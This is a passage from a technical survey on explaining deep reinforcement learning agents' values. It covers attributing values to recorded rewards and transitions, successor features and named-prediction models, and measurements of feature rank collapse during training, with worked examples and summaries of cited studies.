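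A deep Q-network's readout usually meets neither condition of the theorem, because ordinary training doesn't include the penalty and may not reach a stationary point. For such networks, Yeh and colleagues fit a new final layer, with the penalty added, to imitate the old one's outputs. On one image classifier, the new layer's outputs correlated almost perfectly with the original's. But the new layer can be fit on any collection of states, including ones the network never trained on, so a state's share doesn't show that the agent learned anything from it.

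### A value as a sum of recorded rewards

Temporal-difference learning allows a division that is closer to what a value means. For a fixed policy, the least-squares solution used in LS-DQN is w = A⁻¹b. With sums over the records instead of averages, A = Σ φᵢ(φᵢ − γφᵢ′)ᵀ and b = Σ rᵢφᵢ, where φᵢ′ are the features of the next state. Substituting b gives

V(s) = Σ rᵢ · φ(s)ᵀA⁻¹φᵢ

So the value is a weighted sum of the rewards the agent received. The i-th reward has weight φ(s)ᵀA⁻¹φᵢ, which is how much V(s) would rise if that reward had been larger by 1.

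For example, suppose the agent moved from state 1 to state 2 with no reward in one game, then finished with a reward of 1. In another game, it started in state 2 and finished with a reward of 3. Each state has its own indicator feature, and γ = 0.9. The value of state 2 is the average reward, 2, and the value of state 1 is 0.9 · 2 = 1.8. In the sum for state 1, each final reward has a weight of 0.45, the discount factor split equally between the two records.

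This division does not depend on the choice of coordinates. If φ is replaced by Mφ for an invertible matrix M, A becomes MAMᵀ, and the matrices cancel in φ(s)ᵀA⁻¹φᵢ. An analyst can therefore trace a value to past rewards without knowing which axes of the feature space are meaningful. The similarities in the ridge formula are preserved only under rotations, because the penalty depends on the length of w. LS-DQN's prior adds a term that comes from the old trained weights and cannot be attributed to any record in the store.

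However, a reward's share is not the same as the effect of removing its record. Removing a record deletes the reward and also changes A, because the regression loses a transition. The change in the value is

−δᵢ · φ(s)ᵀA⁻¹φᵢ / (1 − hᵢ)

where δᵢ = rᵢ + γw·φᵢ′ − w·φᵢ is the record's temporal-difference error and hᵢ = (φᵢ − γφᵢ′)ᵀA⁻¹φᵢ measures how much the fit depends on that record. The weight is the same as before, but it now multiplies the error instead of the reward.

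| Record | Share of state 1's value | Value of state 1 without the record |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 to state 2, reward 0 | 0 | No estimate, because no data on state 1 remain |
| State 2 to the end, reward 1 | 0.45 | 2.7 |
| State 2 to the end, reward 3 | 1.35 | 0.9 |

The reward of 1 has a positive share of the value, but removing that record would raise the value because the reward was below average. The transition from state 1 to state 2 has no share, even though the estimate depends on it completely.

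### Influential records in hospital data

Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*, measured a transition's influence by how much the estimated value changes when the transition is removed from the data. *Off-policy evaluation* estimates the value of one policy from data collected under another, which is useful where trying out a policy could hurt someone. For a linear value function, they derived exact influence formulas, equivalent to the one above, that avoid refitting the model for each removed transition. Their experiments instead used an estimator that averages over nearby recorded states. Its values are also weighted sums of the recorded rewards.

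The method flagged each transition that would change the estimate by more than 5%, and an expert judged whether it was plausible. In a cancer simulator, it flagged nothing in a case where the estimate was accurate to within 1%. In a case with too little data, where the estimate was off by 38%, it flagged a sequence of transitions that ended where the data ran out.

Gottesman and colleagues then evaluated a policy for treating dangerously low blood pressure in intensive care, using 6,863 transitions from 346 patient records. The method flagged six transitions, one of which had an influence of 29%. It showed a sudden, untreated drop in blood pressure in an otherwise stable patient. An intensive care doctor judged that the reading was probably a measurement error or a brief, harmless episode. Another flagged transition seemed to have a wrong time stamp, which made a treatment appear one step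 too late. After the researchers corrected these two records, neither was influential any more.

This is a practical success for explanation by examples, since a doctor can judge a blood pressure reading but not a feature weight. But influence depends on the estimator as well as the data. When Gottesman and colleagues applied three other estimators to the same simulated data, each gave a different set of most influential trajectories. A group's influence also isn't always the sum of its members' influences. In a chain of transitions that leads to a large reward, removing any one link can have the same effect as removing the whole chain. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) describes the opposite case, in which a group of related examples has a much larger effect than the sum of its members' effects.

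### When the encoder learns from the same data

The ridge formula and the sum over recorded rewards both describe a refitted readout on a fixed encoder. In a deep network, the same experiences also trained the encoder, and neither formula includes that effect.

The weights of a readout trained by plain gradient steps can also be written as a sum over past experience. Each step adds a multiple of the current features to w, so after T steps

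V(s) = w₀·φ(s) + Σ αδₜ · φₜ·φ(s)

where w₀ holds the starting weights, δₜ is the error at step t and α is the step size (leaving out the constant b). But φₜ are the features that the encoder produced *at that time*, while φ(s) comes from the final encoder. If the encoder has changed a lot in between, a large φₜ·φ(s) need not mean that the two states are alike in any respect.

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduces TracIn, a method that compares the gradients of a training example and a test example at several saved stages of training. In a test with 10% of the training images mislabeled, TracIn placed more than 80% of the mislabeled images in the first fifth of its ranking, using only the last layer's gradients. Representer points and another method that treats the lower layers as frozen placed fewer than half there.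 So using several stages of training helped even when the gradients came only from the last layer.

Looking at other layers may help more. Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022), in *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, argue that last-layer influence can mislead. Different examples use much the same features in the last layer, so many receive large scores that cancel out. In a small text classifier, the average similarity between two examples' gradients rose from 0.035 in the first layer to 0.23 in the last.

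Yeh and colleagues tested the influence scores by deleting the examples that most supported a prediction and retraining the whole network. For a classifier of toxic comments, deleting the examples picked by a first-layer version of TracIn lowered the correct class's score by 0.100 on average. The drop was 0.013 with the last-layer version and 0.008 with representer points. The criticism is more convincing because Yeh had also led the work on representer points.

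For a readout fitted to a frozen encoder, the removal formula above still gives the exact effect of deleting a record. Yeh and colleagues limit their claim about cancellation to networks trained as a whole to produce a single classification score, and note that it may not hold if only the last layer is trained. The deletion tests show that the formula's result is a poor guide to what would happen if the encoder were retrained too. Those tests used language classifiers, so how poor a guide it is for value networks is still an open question.

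### When the agent chooses its own data

Attribution is harder still when an agent learns by acting, because each experience changes the policy, and the policy determines what the agent experiences next. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) distinguishes two counterfactuals for removing an experience. One keeps everything recorded afterwards, and the other lets the agent collect new data without that experience. They agree for a fixed dataset but differ once the learner shapes its own data.

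In *A Snapshot of Influence*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) avoid the problem by looking at one round of training at a time, since the data stay fixed within a round. They applied a version of TracIn to PPO agents and attributed actions and returns, rather than values, to individual records. The most harmful records tended to have wrong advantage estimates. In the grid game FrozenLake, for example, many of their estimates had the opposite sign to the advantage that Hu and colleagues measured by playing on from the same position. Removing harmful records improved training. *RL-IF* (2026) extends this work to a record's influence on later rounds.

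Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026), in *D'BEAST*, obtained exact answers by using a simpler agent that learned to drive in a simulator with a table of values. Such a table is a linear value function with one fixed indicator feature for each state–action pair. Since there was no encoder to retrain, they could replay the training log exactly while leaving out chosen experiences or removing only their penalties. On the hardest route, the trained agent reached the goal from 33 of 40 starting positions. It never reached the goal when they removed all the bad experiences, such as collisions and leaving the road, from the final stage of training, or when they kept those experiences and removed only the penalties.

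They also looked for the experiences behind single decisions. In one state, the agent steered left and braked instead of driving straight on with the throttle open, and the values of the two actions differed by 6.14. The reason was a single event in training episode 435, when driving straight on from that state took the car off the road. Without that event, the agent would have driven straight on, by a margin of 1.49. Restoring the event without its penalty shifted the margin by 1.97 towards braking, mainly because the episode ended there, and the penalty shifted it by another 5.66. A method that attributes values only to rewards would miss the effect of the episode ending.

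In 46 of 47 such decisions, removing or neutralizing a small group of bad experiences made the agent switch to the failing policy's action. The median group contained one experience. This precision is due in large part to the table, in which an experience directly changes only one entry. Irfan and colleagues also kept the rest of the log fixed, so their results don't show what the agent would have learned if it had kept driving without those experiences.

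## Features whose meaning is fixed in advance

Naming the features of a trained network is slow, and the names are often incomplete. A designer can instead build the network so that the inputs to its final step have names from the start. The designer chooses a few measurable events, such as deliveries or collisions, and trains the network to predict how much of each to expect. The final step turns these predictions into a value.

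### Successor features

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, start from the reward. Suppose that the expected reward at each step is a weighted sum, w·φ. In this section, φ describes what happens in a single step, not the activations of the last hidden layer. For any fixed policy, it follows that

Q(s,a) = E[w·φ₁ + γw·φ₂ + γ²w·φ₃ + …] = w·E[φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + …] = w·ψ(s,a)

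We can move the weights outside the expectation because they are the same at every step. The vector ψ(s,a) contains the *successor features*, the expected discounted sums of the features in φ. The value is again a linear readout, with ψ in place of the last hidden layer, but now each weight is the reward for one unit of a feature, and each component of ψ predicts how much of that feature is still to come.

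Successor features satisfy their own Bellman equation, ψ(s,a) = E[φ₁ + γψ(s′,a′)]. Any algorithm that learns values can therefore learn ψ by treating each feature as a reward. Each component has its own training target, which removes the ambiguity of coordinates. The layers that compute ψ are still an ordinary encoder, so we can know what a prediction of 0.5 collisions means without knowing why the network made it.

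For example, a warehouse robot stands at a junction with a parcel. The short route delivers it on the second step but carries a 50% risk of a collision on the first. The long route delivers it on the fourth step without risk. A delivery earns 10, and γ = 0.9.

| | Deliveries (discounted) | Collisions (discounted) | Q if a collision costs 2 | Q if a collision costs 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | 0.9 | 0.5 | 9 − 1 = 8 | 9 − 3 = 6 |
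| Long route | 0.729 | 0 | 7.29 | 7.29 |

When the penalty for a collision is 2, the robot takes the short route, because the faster delivery adds 1.71 and the risk subtracts only 1. Raising the penalty to 6 reverses the choice. The robot needs no new experience to switch routes, because ψ hasn't changed.

Changing the weights gives the value of an existing policy under the new reward, but doesn't find the best policy for that reward. If the robot is one step before the junction and its policy is to take the short route, ψ is 0.9 · (0.9, 0.5) = (0.81, 0.45). Under the higher collision penalty, the policy is therefore worth 8.1 − 2.7 = 5.4. That value is correct for the old policy, but switching to the long route would be worth about 6.56.

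Barreto and colleagues store ψ for several policies, recompute each policy's values with the new weights, and take the action with the highest value under any of them. They proved that the resulting policy is at least as good as every stored one if the values are exact. In a navigation task where the rewards for three types of object kept changing, the method earned more than twice the average return of another method for reusing old policies. In a simulated robot arm task, the agent trained on 4 of 12 target positions and also improved on the other 8. But its features were based on the distances to all 12 targets, so the researchers had already built the test tasks into the features.

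### Why the weights alone can mislead

A feature with a small weight can matter a great deal if it occurs often. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from Ms. Pac-Man. Its agents earned 1 for a normal pill, 5 for a power pill, 20 to 160 for a ghost and −10 for dying. One agent still focused strongly on normal pills because the maze contains so many of them, so the weights alone would have given a wrong picture of its priorities.

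Septon and colleagues used *reward decomposition*, a special case of successor features in which each feature is one part of the reward and the value is the plain sum of the parts' values. In a driving game, their network had two shared hidden layers followed by three linear outputs per action, one each for changing lanes, speeding up and keeping to the right-most lane. This network earned about as much reward as one with a single value per action.

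They then tested whether the parts help people understand an agent. In two studies, with 127 and 159 participants, people judged which of two rewards an agent cared about more. Those who saw bar charts of the separate values did better in both games than those who saw only video clips. One driving agent earned 8 for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. Two groups with charts judged it correctly 55% and 44% of the time, compared with 26% and 18% for two groups without charts.

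This is some of the best evidence that named parts are useful, but Septon and colleagues concede that the task may have suited the charts too well, since people were asked almost directly for what the charts display. In the driving game, the charts improved people's judgements but did not make them more confident or satisfied.

### Embedded self-predictions

A weighted sum cannot express that a delivery is worthless if the parcel broke on the way. Lin, Lam and Fern (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, therefore keep the named predictions but allow a non-linear final step. Their embedded self-prediction (ESP) model works as follows:

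1. The designer lists the features. For a game about landing a spacecraft, these include changes in its distance from the goal, its velocity and its tilt, the use of each engine, and whether it lands safely.
2. One network predicts the discounted future sum of each feature for a given state and action.
3. Another network, the *combiner* C, turns these predictions x into a value, Q(s,a) = C(x).
4. The agent takes the action with the highest value. The predictions in step 2 are about the future under this same policy, so the agent is predicting its own behaviour.

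Each network trains on its own error. The error in the value updates only the combiner, so it cannot move the predictions away from the quantities they are supposed to measure. The policy and the predictions depend on each other, which could make training unstable. Lin and colleagues proved that a tabular version converges if the features are expressive enough, but they did not prove this for neural networks.

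The method uses integrated gradients to explain why the agent prefers action a to action b, with b's predictions as the baseline. Hilton and colleagues also used integrated gradients for CoinRun, but with a baseline of zero. Each prediction's contribution is the difference between its values for a and b, times the combiner's average slope with respect to that prediction along the straight line from b's predictions to a's. The contributions add up to Q(s,a) − Q(s,b).

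With dozens of features, the list of contributions is too long to read. Lin and colleagues shorten it to a *minimal sufficient explanation*, the smallest set of positive contributions that outweighs all the negative ones together. If the contributions are 5, 3, 1 and −4, the 5 alone is enough, because it is greater than 4.

### What a non-linear combiner gives up

With a non-linear combiner, a prediction no longer has one fixed weight. For example, if the combiner C multiplies two predictions and the preferred action has predictions (2, 3), its value is 6.

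| Alternative action | Its value | Contribution of prediction 1 | Contribution of prediction 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| (1, 3) | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Prediction 1 is higher by 1 in both comparisons, but it contributes 2 in one and 3 in the other. The split also depends on the straight-line path. In the top row, changing prediction 1 first and then prediction 2 would give contributions of 1 and 4. The contributions still add up to the whole preference, but they no longer support a general statement such as "a collision lowers the value by 6". A new reward also requires a new combiner, so a designer can't revalue the agent by swapping in new weights.

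### Do named predictions hurt performance?

Lin and colleagues trained each type of agent 10 times on three games. On Lunar Lander and Cart Pole, the ESP agents eventually performed as well as ordinary deep Q-networks. The third game was Tug of War, a strategy game that the researchers built in StarCraft II, where players buy units to attack along two lanes. An ESP agent with 17 features learned to win almost every game against the opponent it trained on, and learned more steadily than the alternatives.

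A network of the same shape, but without training targets for the 17 predictions, consistently failed to learn Tug of War. Lin and colleagues suspect that the narrow layer was too tight a bottleneck without those targets. The ESP agents had extra information in the form of the features, so the comparison shows that named predictions need not hurt performance, but not that naming them improves it.

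The explanations also revealed faults in the agent. In Cart Pole, the agent must balance a pole on a cart without leaving the track. Near the right edge it pushed left, and the explanation correctly identified the edge as the reason. In the mirror image of that situation, near the left edge, it still pushed left. The explanation gave the pole's angle as the reason, which suggests that the agent had not learned how dangerous the left edge was.

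In Tug of War, an agent lost to an unfamiliar opponent because it barely defended the bottom lane, although it could afford to. It preferred this mainly because of the damage it predicted its own units would do in the top lane. Further analysis suggested that it had never lost to such an attack in training. Lin and colleagues selected these cases and left user studies to future work. But the cases show how named predictions can help, because each explanation suggested a specific gap in the training.

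### Expected states and Yau's impossibility argument

In *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) avoid having to choose features by counting visits to every state–action pair. For each state and action, their method learns a *belief map* of the expected discounted number of future visits to each pair. This amounts to successor features with one indicator feature per pair and the rewards as weights. *Predictive representations* (2024), a review, describes the successor representation, an older version with one indicator per state.

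The algorithm updates the map alongside the values, using the same step size and the same next action. If both are stored in tables and start at zero, the map multiplied by the rewards equals Q throughout training. The map can therefore reveal an agent's mistaken expectations. One blackjack agent, trained on a small fixed set of experience, stopped drawing cards too early, and its map showed that it overestimated the chance of going over 21. Simulating future games would not have shown this, because a simulation uses the real odds.

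Yau and colleagues also argue that no method can recover such expectations from the values after training. In their example, the first action leads to one of two branches, and on each the agent can earn 2 or 1. The best return is 2 on both branches, so the value of the starting state does not show which branch the agent will take.

The argument is right about a single value, but the example doesn't show that explanation after training is impossible. Someone who has all the Q-values and knows where each action leads can trace the agent's path by taking the highest-valued action at each step, except where values tie. This shows what the agent will do, but not which outcomes shaped its estimates during training. A deep network's hidden layers may also encode expectations that its output doesn't reveal, and the argument doesn't rule out finding them with a probe.

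For deep networks, the guarantee that the map matches the values no longer holds, because the starting weights are random. The map also comes from a separate network that plays no part in choosing actions, whereas an ESP agent computes its values from its predictions. Size is also a problem, and for Cart Pole the researchers had to divide the states into just 162 bins. They suggest predicting human concepts instead, such as a pinned piece in chess, but then someone has to choose the features again.

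### Valuing footballers with three features

Ide, Someya and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Multi-Agent Learning for Interpretable Action Valuation of All Players in Football*, provide a current example. They valued the actions of all 22 players, using data from 95 matches in Japan's J1 League. An attacker's reward has three features:

- the value of a shot, with weight 1.0;
- an adjustment when possession ends without a shot and outside the attacking third, with weight −0.5;
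- whether the ball is in the attacking third, with weight 0.2.

A small network predicts the sum of each of three features over the rest of the possession. Q is the weighted sum of these predictions, with weights that Ide and colleagues set by hand.

As in Ms. Pac-Man, the weights are a poor measure of importance. The attacking-third feature counts ten times a second, without discounting, so two seconds in the attacking third add 20 · 0.2 = 4 to a player's value. A shot adds at most 1, because its value comes from a map of estimated scoring chances. The term with the smallest weight can therefore easily contribute the most to the value.

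Ide and colleagues also changed the weights after training. When they raised the attacking-third weight from 0.2 to 1.0, the top-rated move for one player changed from backward-right to forward-right. The network had learned from what the players actually did next, so the new values are still based on the old style of play and don't predict what would happen if a team adopted the new priorities. Ide and colleagues therefore call this a sensitivity analysis.

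The main comparison concerns attackers without the ball. An earlier type of model rated running forward as the best move in 99.21% of situations. With the new model, the most common top-rated direction accounted for only 17.63%. The new model therefore avoids rating the same direction best almost everywhere, but this variety is not evidence that it picks good moves, since a model that ranked the nine possible moves at random would put each one first about 11% of the time. The two models also differ in architecture, rewards and training, so named features may not have contributed to the improvement.

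The study offers little outside validation. Teams' average values correlated at 0.29 with their expected goals for the season, compared with −0.37 for the earlier model. With only 20 teams, a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance, and Ide and colleagues present it as exploratory. They also warn against trusting the values for defenders, because the model's inputs lack concepts such as the shape of the defensive line. The named features show what the model adds up, but whether the totals measure good football is still untested.

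### Rewards that don't fit the features

A designer can always make the reward linear in the features by including the reward itself as a feature, so Barreto and colleagues say that assuming a linear reward is not restrictive. But the matching successor feature is then just Q, which explains nothing about Q. With a short list of meaningful features, the assumption can fail badly. *Successor Feature Representations* (2021) tested this on sets of 300 tasks. When the rewards were nearly linear in the features, successor features performed about as well as a method designed for general rewards. When the rewards were strongly non-linear, successor features collected less than half as much reward as that method.

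Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, show that some of these failures are easy to repair. In their example, a company's employees work with toxic substances. If harm rises steeply with a single day's dose, the designer can add each day's harm as an extra feature. Harm that depends on the month's total dose is harder to handle, because successor features contain only *expected* totals.

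Suppose one work schedule always gives an employee a total dose of 10, while another gives 0 or 20 with equal probability. If harm begins at 15, only the second schedule is dangerous. The expected undiscounted total is 10 for both, so even ESP's non-linear combiner could not use that prediction to tell them apart. The designer could include the running total in the state and add a feature for exceeding 15, but only if they knew about the limit before training.

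Omitting a feature can also make an explanation wrong. If the warehouse robot's reward penalizes collisions but the feature list omits them, the fitted weights may assign part of the penalty to fast deliveries, which tend to occur with collisions, and the explanation would then wrongly give speed as the cause.

Lin and colleagues acknowledge that hand-designed features are controversial, but argue that in many applications the features already exist or experts can supply them with reasonable effort. They add that the alternative is to highlight parts of an image, which people then have to interpret. Their argument is convincing for their three games, where the simulator already tracks quantities such as velocity and damage. It is less convincing for a robot that has only a camera, because someone would first have to build a reliable detector for every named event.

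Designers who care only about performance have little reason to fix the meaning of features in advance. In Barreto and colleagues' navigation task, agents that learned their own features reached good performance sooner than agents given features that matched the reward exactly. The researchers suggest that the learned features were active in more situations and so gave a denser training signal. Mertens and colleagues see a trend in successor-feature research towards more powerful learned features, which can represent more rewards but lack predefined meanings.

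## Rank and geometry of the learned features, 2019 to 2026

A designer who chooses the features in advance knows what each one means. For features that a network learns, several groups of researchers have measured the whole feature matrix without interpreting individual features. They measure how many independent directions the features of thousands of states occupy, and whether that number falls during training. This doesn't require naming features or listing the objects on the screen, so researchers can repeat the measurement while any network is training.

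The number also matters to the final layer, because an encoder that loses directions leaves fewer value functions within reach of its readout.

### Singular values and three ways to count them

Counting directions exactly is not very informative, because a direction along which the features barely vary counts as much as any other. *Singular values* measure how large the features are along each direction. The largest, σ₁, is the square root of the sum of all states' squared positions along the direction where that sum is largest. The next, σ₂, is the same quantity for the direction with the largest sum among those at right angles to the first, and so on.

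Take four states and three features:

| State | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.25 | 4.75 | 0 |
| B | 4.75 | 5.25 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0.08 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0.06 |

The singular values are 10, 0.5 and 0.1. Features 1 and 2 are nearly copies of each other, so their sum accounts for the 10 and their difference for the 0.5. Feature 3 accounts for the 0.1. Researchers have counted such values in at least three ways:

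- **Effective rank.** Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, take the smallest number of singular values that make up 99% of their sum. Here the two largest make up 10.5 of 10.6, or 99.06%, so the effective rank is 2.
- **Feature rank.** Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022), in *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, divide each singular value by the square root of the number of states and count the results above 0.01. Here they are 5, 0.25 and 0.05, so the feature rank is 3.
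- **Approximate rank.** Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024), in *No Representation, No Trust*, square the singular values and take the smallest number that make up more than 99% of the total. Here 100 of 100.26 comes from the largest alone, so the approximate rank is 1.

The same matrix can have a rank of 1, 2 or 3 depending on the measure used, so numbers from different papers are not comparable. Moalla and colleagues tracked several of these measures and found that they often rise and fall together, though their absolute values differ a lot.

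Only the feature rank depends on the scale of the features. If every activation in the table shrinks to a hundredth of its size, the feature rank drops from 3 to 1, while the other two measures stay the same. Lyle and colleagues chose their definition because they wanted to detect features that shrink towards zero.

None of the three measures depends on the readout. Suppose the true values are 1 for state A, −1 for state B and 0 for C and D. The weights (2, −2, 0) give these values exactly, so the value depends only on the difference between features 1 and 2. That direction holds about 0.25% of the total in the approximate rank, which does not count it.

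### Which features serve a changing value function

One feature is enough to represent the value function of a single policy, but an agent's policy keeps changing, so its features must be able to represent a series of different value functions.

In *A Geometric Perspective on Optimal Representations for Reinforcement Learning*, Bellemare, Dabney and colleagues (2019) defined the best features as those whose weighted sums come closest to the value functions of all policies in a given environment. They showed that it is enough to fit a subset of these functions, which they called adversarial value functions. Fitting every policy's value function exactly may take as many features as there are states, so a smaller set usually has to fit some of them badly.

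The training method also influences which features a network learns. *Bootstrapped Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Le Lan et al., 2023) shows that, for most environments, bootstrapping and training on observed returns lead to different features even when the policy is fixed.

A two-state example shows the difference. State A leads to state B, state B leads to itself, and γ = 0.5. If the rewards in the two states are r_A and r_B, the values are

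V(A) = r_A + r_B and V(B) = 2r_B

Suppose the network has only one feature but must predict values for many rewards, with r_A and r_B independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Training on observed returns favours the feature that fits these values with the least squared error. This feature is about 1 in state A and 1.62 in state B, and the expected squared error, summed over the two states, is 0.76.

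Bootstrapping favours a feature that is 1 in both states and so cannot distinguish them. Even with the best possible weight, its expected error is 1. However, this feature predicts its own next value perfectly, because it is always 1. A feature that is 1 in one state and 1.62 in the other does not, since its next value is 1.62 from both states. Bootstrapping trains the network towards its own estimates for the next state, so it favours features that persist from one step to the next. These features span an invariant subspace of the transition matrix, the condition that Song and colleagues had to assume for non-linear encoders.

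### Falling rank under bootstrapping

Kumar and colleagues trained deep Q-networks *offline*, meaning on a fixed set of recorded Atari games with no further play. After an initial period, the effective rank of a 512-unit layer fell steadily, often to between 20 and 100, and the agents' scores generally fell with it. A dataset four times as large did not prevent the decline. The same decline occurred in simulated robot control and in small gridworlds.

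Agents that continued to play showed a similar pattern. A deep Q-network normally makes one update for every four steps of play. When Kumar and colleagues increased the number of updates per step to learn more from the same experience, the rank fell sooner and the agents played worse.

Several controls point to bootstrapping as a cause:

- The rank also fell when the policy was fixed, so the changing policy was not to blame.
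- It fell even when they restarted the network from new random weights before each round of fitting, which rules out damage left over from earlier rounds.
- It did not collapse when they trained the network on observed returns instead of bootstrapped targets.
- In the gridworld, where they could compute the optimal values exactly, training directly on those values gave a much higher rank.

In the gridworld, Kumar and colleagues also fitted a new linear readout to the optimal values at successive stages of training. As the rank collapsed, the error of this fit rose, and by the end the features could not predict the optimal values at all. The rising error is stronger evidence of damage than the falling rank alone, because the fit tests whether the lost directions were needed to represent the optimal values.

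Their explanation is that each round of bootstrapping trains the network on targets made partly from its own earlier outputs. Gradient descent fits strong patterns in the targets before weak ones, so each round loses some of the weak patterns, and the next round's targets contain less of them. For example, if each round preserved 90% of a strong pattern and 50% of a weak one, then after ten rounds with no new reward, 35% of the strong pattern would remain but only 0.1% of the weak one.

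In reality the rewards enter the targets again at every round. Kumar and colleagues include this in a simplified mathematical model and prove that the effective rank of the map from rewards to values tends to fall. But the model does not predict an unlimited collapse. If a round carries over a fraction s of a pattern and then adds the same reward again, the pattern approaches a size of

1 + s + s² + … = 1/(1 − s)

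For s = 0.9 and s = 0.1, the limits are 10 and about 1.1, so the strong pattern ends up nine times as large as the weak one, and the gap then stops growing. A second model, of networks with several linear layers, predicts a continuing decline near the solution. It adds a penalty on rank to the training objective to represent gradient descent's bias toward low rank, so it partly assumes the tendency it is meant to explain.

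Kumar and colleagues then tried to prevent the collapse by penalizing the gap between the largest and smallest squared singular values. With a small offline dataset, the penalty improved the deep Q-network on all 16 Atari games, with a median gain of 74.5%. It improved conservative Q-learning, a method designed for offline data, on 11 of the 16, with a median gain of 14.1%. For agents that continued to play, the penalty raised the median performance of Rainbow, a deep Q-network with several refinements, by 20.6%, but lowered that of the plain deep Q-network by 11.5%. Kumar and colleagues concluded that the penalty treats a symptom rather than the root cause.

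### Features that shrink when rewards are rare

Lyle and colleagues studied agents that could play without limit, and found that feature rank depended heavily on how often rewards came. They compared Pong, where points come often, with Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent can play for a very long time without scoring. In Montezuma's Revenge, several agents' feature rank fell during training. The worst case was QR-DQN, whose readout predicts many quantiles of the return for each action.

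In an idealized network with many outputs and fixed random readout weights, the features must shrink to zero to fit the correct predictions of an agent that never finds a reward. Those predictions are all zero, and because the weights point in all directions, only zero features make every output zero. QR-DQN comes closest to this case because it has so many outputs. Rectified units make the collapse worse, because a unit pushed below zero for every input receives no further gradient and may never recover.

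In this idealized case, the features change over training time t according to

Φₜ = exp(−t(I − γP)) Φ₀

where P is the transition matrix. Apply this to the two-state example above, starting with one indicator feature per state:

| After t = 10, without rewards | Features of A | Features of B | Effective rank | Feature rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapping | (0.00005, 0.0067) | (0, 0.0067) | 1 | 0 |
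| Observed returns | (0.00005, 0) | (0, 0.00005) | 2 | 0 |

Bootstrapping and training on observed returns both shrink the features until the feature rank is zero. But bootstrapping shrinks the persistent feature more slowly than the rest, so the two states also end up with nearly the same features. Training on observed returns, which are all zero here, shrinks every direction equally, so the states stay distinct relative to the size of their features. This agrees with Kumar and colleagues' finding that the effective rank did not collapse without bootstrapping.

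Small features are a practical problem because the linear update changes each readout weight in proportion to its feature. If all the features are zero, the readout weights cannot change. A network with nonzero features also outputs zero when its readout weights are zero, but it can update them from its first reward.

Lyle and colleagues also compared rank with scores on games where Rainbow plays worse than humans. Agents with a low feature rank all scored less than half the human average, while those with a high rank tended to do better. The researchers concluded that a sufficiently high rank seems necessary for progress but does not guarantee it. One agent on a version of Pong with fewer rewards began to learn only after its rank recovered. But rare rewards both lower the rank and make a game hard to learn, so the comparison across games cannot separate the effect of low rank from that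 of rare rewards.

Lyle and colleagues provided better evidence through an intervention. They attached ten extra linear outputs to the last hidden layer and trained them to keep producing their starting outputs, scaled up by a factor of 100, which makes it hard for the features to collapse. This greatly improved Rainbow's play on Montezuma's Revenge and improved its overall results across 57 Atari games, although it slowed learning on some, such as Asteroids.

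The method's benefit must come from how its extra outputs affect learning in the earlier layers, because giving the readout more varied features was not enough. Lyle and colleagues tested this by joining the outputs of a separate random network to the learned features and letting the readout use both. These agents played no better than ordinary Rainbow. Doubling the width of the last hidden layer reduced the harm in games where the method had slowed learning, which suggests that the original layer had been too small to preserve its old features and learn new ones.

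### Collapse in the policy's own features

In an actor-critic agent, the policy, the value function or both can collapse. Moalla and colleagues trained PPO agents with a separate network for each, so they could tell which one failed. The approximate rank of the policy network's features declined in five of six Atari games and in seven of eight robot control settings (four tasks, each with two activation functions). In some cases the rank collapsed entirely, and the agent's performance collapsed at the same time.

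In the Atari game Phoenix, the value network still had a high rank when the policy failed. In most of the environments tested, the value network's rank dropped only after the policy had begun to play badly and rewards had become rarer. In Gravitar, which has few rewards to begin with, the value network collapsed first. An analyst who monitored only the value readout would have missed the start of most of these failures.

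At the end of a collapse, every unit in the policy's last hidden layer output zero for every input. The readout then depended only on its bias terms, so the agent chose among its actions with the same near-uniform probabilities in every state. These agents would have passed a standard check on PPO agents, which tests whether their choices are still varied enough.

PPO updates the policy several times on each batch of recorded play. To prevent sudden changes, it stops counting a recorded action in the update once the action's probability has moved a set distance in the favoured direction. Moalla and colleagues found that this safeguard became ineffective as the features collapsed. This can be explained by the linear readout: if two states have nearly the same features, an update meant for one also changes the action probabilities in the other, even if the other has already reached its limit.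 More updates per batch made the collapse come sooner. Adding a training term that limited how much the last hidden layer's inputs could change reduced the problem.

### Does rank predict performance?

Given these findings, a researcher might want to use rank to score candidate agents, especially in offline learning, where testing several of them may be expensive or dangerous. Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022) tested this idea on a much wider range of networks and settings in *An empirical study of implicit regularization in deep offline RL*.

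Agents whose features had a higher effective rank scored higher on Atari games in experiments with one algorithm, one batch size and a few learning rates. The relationship disappeared, and almost reversed, when Gulcehre and colleagues included more kinds of network and a wider range of settings. Some agents with collapsed rank played as well as the best, and some with high rank played badly.

Much of the difference came from the activation function. The study compared 256 configurations on Asterix and Gravitar, some with rectified units and some with tanh units. On Gravitar, rectified networks with above-median rank had a normalized score 1.15 higher than the other rectified networks. For tanh networks, the gap was 0.19. Changing from rectified to tanh units raised the effective rank by about 67 on average, without a matching improvement in play.

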